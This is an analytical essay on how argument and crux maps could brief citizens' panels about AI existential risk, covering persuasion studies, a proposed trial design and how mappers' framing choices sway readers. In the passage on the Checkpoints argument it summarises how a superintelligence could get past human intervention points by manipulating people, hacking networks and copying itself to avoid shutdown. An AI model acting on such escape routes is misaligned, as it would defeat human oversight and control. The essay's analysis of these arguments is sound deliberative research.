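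Newcomers probably moved most because people who knew the subject had heard the arguments before. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who had usually thought about AI risk for much longer, hardly moved in eight weeks. Most members of a citizens' panel would be newcomers. If an hour with one speaker can move them by 12 points, the choice of speakers could affect their estimates more than the format of the briefing paper.

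The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Kestin and Soares see the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people updated their beliefs with greater clarity, but it could equally mean that Soares was persuasive. The survey had no questions about what people understood, such as why other experts think the risk is low.

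The study can't show how much of the change came from the arguments themselves. It had no control group, and the speaker whose case the audience was judging co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and their median estimate was already far above the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. The researchers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which could have affected people's answers. Testing whether newcomers will be persuaded by any good speaker would require repeating the event with a sceptic as the speaker.

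### A chatbot that asks what would change your mind

CivicChats is a University of Chicago chatbot for people deciding how to vote on ballot measures. The university's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes three modes that users can choose between. One answers factual questions about a measure without favouring a side. Another argues against the user's position. The third asks users what values lie behind their reaction, what their position depends on, and what it would take to change their view. That last question is a request for a crux, so this mode is a little like one half of a double crux conversation.

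The team is comparing the three modes with alternatives without a chatbot. The preregistered study will measure how well voters understand the measures and their trade-offs, how confident they are in their decisions, and how well they justify them. The university's announcement contains no results. Even good results might not carry over to an AI panel, because voters often decide ballot measures based on values they already hold. A voter needs no special knowledge to say what would change their mind about a local tax, but someone has to have heard of deceptive alignment to name it as a crux.

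### A trial that would answer the question

No published trial seems to have given lay people a crux map of AI catastrophe, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. The design has precedents. Morrell, Smith and Spada's *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse* describes a randomised trial of argument visualisation in online discussion. The project behind *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) compared several kinds of deliberation, from a single two-hour session to a citizens' panel of two and a half days, with a control group that only received reading materials.

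A trial of crux maps would need to separate the effect of the diagram from the effect of marking the cruxes. It could do this with five groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Prose | An ordinary briefing with the arguments on both sides |
| Outline | The same claims as an indented list |
| Outline with cruxes | The list, with each expert's cruxes marked |
| Map | The same claims as a diagram |
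| Crux map | The diagram, with each expert's cruxes marked |

Everyone would get the same dozen claims and half an hour to study them. The experts would approve the wording and say which claims are cruxes for them.

For the main test, participants could watch a recorded debate between two different experts, because two of the groups could copy those cruxes from the page if asked to name them. For each of eight claims, participants would say whether learning if it was true would greatly change the first expert's estimate, the second's, both or neither. The researchers would mark these responses against the experts' own private answers to the same questions. Participants would also write two questions for the experts, and graders who didn't know which group they were in would judge whether each question was about a real disagreement.

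Before participants read, straight afterwards and a week later, the researchers should also ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is and how confident they are in that estimate. There is no correct estimate to compare these with, but if people who read the same claims in two formats give clearly different estimates on average, one of the formats is probably swaying them. If a format raises confidence without raising test scores, members will feel better informed than they are, which a survey like the one at Harvard couldn't detect.

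The participants should be a sample of the public, balanced in the same way as a citizens' panel, and they should take a short verbal reasoning test so that the researchers can see who benefits. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.3, this gives about 175 people per group. If 30% of participants don't return after a week, as happened with Dwyer and colleagues' students, each group must start with 250, or 1,250 people in all. The researchers could also combine groups, for example by comparing both diagrams with both outlines. If the outline with cruxes works as well as the crux map, organisers won't need to draw a diagram.

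This would still only test people reading alone. Members of a real panel talk to each other and their answers become more alike, so 12 people at one table provide less information than 12 separate readers. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people at a table and ρ measures how alike their answers are. With 12 people and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1. Comparing only two formats would take about 31 tables for each, or 744 people in total, even if nobody dropped out. It would make sense to test all five formats on individuals first and then compare the best one with the prose briefing at tables, while also recording drop-out, moderators' hours and how well members thought they had worked together.

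## How the mapper's choices shape what readers see

A trial like that would give everyone the same dozen claims, so it couldn't show whether a different dozen would have led people to different conclusions. Somebody has to choose the claims, and neat boxes and arrows can make that choice look like a fact about the debate. A position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems, criticizes abstract reasoning about long-term AI risk for a similar "illusion of neutrality". It argues that a focus on human survival seems impartial because almost nobody opposes survival, but that this focus directs attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to measure.

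### Six choices

The mapper starts by choosing the root claim, then leaves out whatever doesn't bear on it, however important. The root claim also determines which things the map treats as one subject. *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), a commentary in *Big Data & Society*, examines how people came to treat AI as a single thing. A root claim about "AI" groups face recognition, chatbots and a hypothetical superintelligence together. This grouping better suits someone who expects today's systems to develop into a superintelligence than someone who doesn't.

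The mapper also decides who counts as a party to the dispute. The organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration recruited two camps. A forum post from the same year, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, divides the debate into three camps. "Doomers" fear the end of the world, "realists" worry about what powerful people will do with AI, and "boosters" fear that regulation will cost humanity the benefits. One reader objected that this left out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who warn of catastrophe while building the technology. Another thought the word "realist" already favoured that side. People who think AI is no big deal also came up in the discussion. They have little reason to argue about it, so a map compiled from public arguments will tend to miss them.

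A mapper can make a side look stronger by splitting its case into more arguments. AI Impacts' list has ten numbered arguments for existential risk with the replies underneath, so a reader who counts headings finds ten arguments for the risk and none against. Putting several reasons in one box can make a side look weaker, because a good objection to one of them can seem to refute them all.

Wording can settle a question before anyone argues about it. Calling discrimination a "short-term" problem suggests it will soon be over. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) opposes defining AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems, and treats work on bias, misinformation and privacy as continuous with the rest of the field. Two panels on "AI safety" could hear quite different evidence because their organisers defined the term differently.

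Order and position matter too, since readers may assume that what is at the top of the page is most important. The mapper must also choose what to score as a crux. A panel that saw that compulsory testing scored zero in the 2023 study could easily conclude that testing doesn't matter, when the score only means that the answer wouldn't change the median participants' estimates of catastrophe.

### One dispute under three roots

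Suppose a panel hears from three people. One is the alarmed expert from the earlier example, who puts the risk at 33% overall, or 5% if capability doesn't rise in jumps. The others, a campaigner and an enthusiast, both use the calm expert's figures of 0.7% overall and 30% if capability does rise in jumps.

The campaigner wants developers to slow down because AI systems already discriminate in hiring and policing. The enthusiast opposes a slowdown because it would delay new medicines, but would accept one if the risk were 30%. The alarmed expert wants a slowdown and would still want one if the risk were 5%.

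| Claim | Root: AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Root: Frontier AI development should be slowed | Root: Which AI harms deserve attention first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability will rise in sudden jumps. | Crux for all three | Crux for the enthusiast only | Possible crux for the campaigner |
| AI systems discriminate in hiring and policing. | Absent | Crux for the campaigner | Crux for the campaigner |
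| Faster AI progress will bring new medicines sooner. | Absent | Crux for the enthusiast | Absent |
| A certain harm should come before a much larger but unlikely one. | Absent | Absent | Crux for the campaigner |

The campaigner and the enthusiast are indistinguishable under the first root, but under the second they are opponents, and the campaigner sides with the alarmed expert. The forum post describes a similar real case, the 2023 Munk Debate, in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell jointly opposed the claim that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun argued that the problems were technical and that people would solve them. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term and was more worried about jobs and disinformation. The post's author thought both argued well but found it hard to fit their arguments together. A debate about regulation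 would probably have put the two speakers on opposite sides.

The third root changes what the numbers mean. On a map about the probability of catastrophe, the campaigner's 0.7% looks like a reason not to worry. On a map about priorities, the alarmed expert can multiply it by 8 billion people, get 56 million expected deaths, and ask why discrimination should come first. The campaigner might then give either of two replies that have no place on the first map. One is that harms that are certain should take priority, which is an evaluative premise. The other is to reject the multiplication, as AlgorithmWatch probably would, since it thinks that mathematical rigour in such arguments is a pretence that "masks our ignorance".

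Each root question also leaves something out. The third covers only harms, not benefits, so the enthusiast has little to contribute. It also presupposes that one kind of harm must come first, which someone who wants to work on several at once would dispute.

### Three sceptical arguments

Critics of the focus on existential risk have mostly written for newspapers, magazines and blogs. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three of these critics' arguments as numbered premises and judged all three inadequate.

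The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies focus public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion is that it does distract them.

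For each effect attributed to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about existential risk. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, though they allow for some trade-offs.

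These doubts about the causal claim are reasonable, but the California bills show only that present harms got some attention, not whether they would otherwise have got more. The reconstruction also combines all four effects in one premise, so the premise is false if any of them is missing, even though one alone could be enough to distract people. Some critics are instead making a claim about priorities, which could be right even if nobody has been distracted so far. In 2023, for example, Connected by Data, a British group that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, told the government that near-term harms and benefits "must not be overlooked" because of a focus on extreme risks.

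The Argument from Human Frailty runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance and malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

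The conclusion is that there is indeed little need.

Swoboda and colleagues object most to step 5, because someone may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. They also think step 1 is either doubtful or empty. Several research teams might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If a defender counts their lack of coordination as a human failing, then every harm from technology results from human failings, and the premise is no longer specific to AI. The failings may also be too deep to fix in time.

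The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument starts from the idea that a superintelligence couldn't threaten humanity without passing several points at which people could intervene. There are five on the list:

- building the system at all
- giving up control of the resources it needs
- fully automating the economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- being able to switch it off

Since each is an opportunity to intervene, people are able to prevent the catastrophe if they decide well.

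Swoboda and colleagues think the last four would fail, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and copy itself to other computers. They find the first more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. As evidence against such agreement, they point out that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, though this is weak evidence about what companies would do after a frightening accident.

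Much of their case against the later checkpoints also follows from their definition of superintelligence, which includes being far better than people at planning and persuasion. Someone who expects gradual progress will imagine people catching a much weaker system at those checkpoints. The dispute then returns to Jumps, which isn't one of the numbered premises.

The three arguments do different work under the three roots.

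| Argument | Catastrophe by 2100 | Slowing development | Which harms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Absent, because it gives no reason to think catastrophe unlikely | Disputes one reason for slowing down, but not the slowdown itself | Central |
| Human Frailty | Lowers the risk only if people do reduce their failings | Supports rules for developers and users, which may or may not slow them down | Supports starting with ordinary failings, since this helps against both kinds of harm |
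| Checkpoints | Counts against the root only if people will use their opportunities | Supports the root if the best opportunity comes before anyone builds the system | Supports leaving takeover until later, if the later opportunities are good |

The Checkpoints argument is on opposite sides of the debate under the first and second roots. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who used it to reassure people about a hypothetical doomsday computer: "don't build one." As policy advice, this is close to what supporters of a halt want, and Swoboda and colleagues describe the pause letter as an application of the checkpoints principle.

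The reaction to the same letter shows how the Distraction Argument works under the second root. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society. They objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute any of the premises to a particular critic, and they put an argument's logic ahead of fidelity to what people wrote, so no critic has to stand by their version. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. A panel should ask a critic to rewrite the premises before using them, though this doesn't make the objections wrong. In describing the other side, Swoboda and colleagues say that Carlsmith doesn't define existential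 risk and that his scenarios ultimately lead to extinction. But his 2021 report defines existential catastrophe, and the definition also covers permanent disempowerment without extinction.

### Asking experts what has been controversial

Sociologists map disputes over technology in another way, called controversy mapping. They study who argues about what, and where, and they don't need a root claim. Shaping AI, a research project in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, used this approach to study disputes over AI. The British team's study is *AI as super-controversy* (Marres, Castelle and colleagues, 2024).

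In autumn 2021 the Shaping AI team asked British researchers, activists, policymakers and artists who worked on AI and society to name the most important AI controversies of the previous ten years, including any that others might have overlooked. According to the workshop report, *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), facial recognition came up most often, and corporate research culture and bias in data and machines were also prominent. The report's written summary doesn't list existential risk among the leading topics.

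This doesn't show that the respondents thought a catastrophe unlikely. They answered a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the question was about past controversies, which favours harms that have already happened. If the team had asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, the same people could have answered without mentioning facial recognition.

The team then chose five controversies for closer study. In March 2023, about 35 of the consultation's respondents assessed them in small groups at a workshop in London.

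| Controversy | What people argued about | Who took part, in the groups' view | How easy to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending | Experts and policymakers | Both easy and hard |
| NHS and DeepMind | A health service giving patients' data to Google's AI company | Experts and the public | Both easy and hard |
| Predicting sexual orientation | Research that used neural networks to guess it from photographs of faces | Experts and everybody | Hard |
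| Machine learning as the way to AGI | Whether current methods can get there | Experts | Mostly easy |
| Large language models | Environmental cost, bias and corporate control of research | Experts | Hard |

The team chose controversies for which respondents had suggested many research publications. Respondents who raised facial recognition were mostly concerned about its use in schools, streets and transport, but the only related controversy among the five chosen is about predicting sexual orientation. So even when a study begins with an open question, the researchers narrow the answers according to what they want to examine.

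The fourth controversy is close to "ML scales to AGI?", a box on Cottier and Shah's diagram, where a "yes" favours safety research on today's systems. At the workshop, the same question led to discussion of companies taking personal data on a massive scale and regulators always being one step behind. A panel that saw only one of these maps would not realise that the question also matters for the other reason.

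Across all five controversies, the groups thought that a few actors held most of the power. A crux map of the workshop would probably have left this out, because everyone agreed on it. The researchers also have their own views. *The Shape-Shifter* (Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, 2026), an article about the workshop method, says that media coverage often exaggerates AI's capacity to cause "existential harms".

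Shaping AI also ran the consultation in the other three countries, finishing in 2023. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deep controversies, in which a particular use of AI causes trouble for identifiable people, from wide ones about generative AI, which touch on many topics but connect only weakly to each. It argues that deep controversies have more potential for democratic governance because they tend to involve organised communities with a clear stake. Existential risk seems to be an extreme case of a wide controversy, since everyone is affected and no particular community represents them. That may be a reason to have a panel chosen by lot consider it.

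*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint that responds to this research, questions whether these are controversies in the usual sense. It treats public engagement with AI mainly as a displaced form of political conflict. If that is right, a map of people's claims will miss the source of the conflict, whichever root the mapper chooses.

### Mappers who have reached a verdict

In 2023 Maxime Fournes drafted a framework for mapping the debate about artificial superintelligence. He was open that he did so because he thought the case for existential risk was compelling, and that fallacious or ill-informed counterarguments were preventing the public from seeing it. The framework has four hypotheses, one of which is that people will create superintelligence within 20 years. Together they imply that the risk is real. Contributors collect arguments for and against each hypothesis,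 sort them into two trees, and write a summary at every branching point. A reader who sees "Likely" beside a hypothesis can open the tree to find out why.

Fournes wrote that he had hoped to find a serious case against the risk, but that most opponents used fallacies or dodged the question. He acknowledged that his worked example reflected his own bias. He invited contributors from every side to correct it, but left the website for doing so to future work.

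Some of the evasion he found may come from his choice of root. The Distraction Argument isn't about whether any of his four hypotheses is true, so on his map it can only look like an evasion. A critic who thinks a small risk of extinction shouldn't take priority over discrimination would look evasive too, because the framework doesn't include the question they are answering.

Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has also written a personal response to sceptics, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Its title makes his position clear. Readers can allow for a stated position more easily than a hidden one, and someone who wants to refute an argument may study it more carefully than a neutral summariser would. But an organiser who uses such a list of arguments should ask a sceptic what is missing from it.

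### How much the frame sways readers

In AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate depended on how the question was framed, which suggests that wording can sway even specialists. Neither Dwyer and colleagues nor Anastasiou and De Liddo compared maps that differed only in the order or size of the claims, so their experiments can't show whether a mapper could sway readers that way. It is still a concern, because Dwyer's students had trouble working out which side a claim was on, and people who can't follow the links may go by the number of boxes or by whatever is at the top.

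Organisers could test whether order affects readers' views by printing two versions of a map, one with the order reversed, giving each to half the members, and asking for their views before any discussion. A panel of 40, with 20 people per version, would probably detect only a very large effect (d of about 0.9). Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about nine such panels.

### The defence, and four safeguards

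Someone has to choose the central question, the parties and the order for any briefing, including a prose summary of "both sides" or a hearing with two speakers. The best defence of maps is that they make these choices easier to challenge. Readers noticed that Cottier and Shah's diagram omitted misuse, and readers of the 2026 probability tree soon named nodes they wanted. Such gaps are harder to find in 20 pages of prose. But most of the people who found them already knew the subject. A newcomer can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it, so organisers need other safeguards.

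One remedy is to let each camp approve its own branch. This would catch errors like the one about Carlsmith and let critics restate the Distraction Argument as a claim about priorities. But it can't correct a bad choice of root or help a camp that the organisers left out. In the example, the campaigner could approve every word about the 0.7% and still find that the map contained none of their reasons.

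Using several roots deals with that problem. Three maps of a dozen boxes each would be a lot to read, but a table like the first one above fits on half a page and would let members see which claims matter for one question but not another. The organisers would still choose the roots, so they should ask each expert beforehand, "What question do you think this panel should answer?"

Publishing sources and a log of changes takes little work once someone is keeping records. One of the 2019 diagram's authors later had to reconstruct the purpose of an arrow, which a log would have recorded. The log should also list the claims and links that the mappers considered and dropped. Panel members will rarely have time to read it, so its main users would be journalists and campaigners who want to check the organisers' work.

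The last safeguard is to let participants add or reject questions, as they did at the London workshop. Gobbo and colleagues gave each group a grid with five axes, including how much an issue mattered, who took part and how few people held the power. Participants cut strips of cardboard to mark their positions. Every group departed from the instructions in some way. The COMPAS group cut a strip into small pieces to show how participation excludes people. A member of the machine learning group objected that a few simple scales couldn't describe the subject, and other people bent or notched their strips to give two answers at once.

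The organisers welcomed this, but the participants were experts who had already answered the consultation, and the five controversies were fixed before they arrived. People chosen by lot may be slower to tell organisers that they have asked the wrong question. To invite objections, a facilitator could show members the roots in the first session, before any expert speaks, and ask what they would add or remove. This has to happen early because members may choose a question that none of the invited experts can answer, and the organisers will need time to find someone who can.
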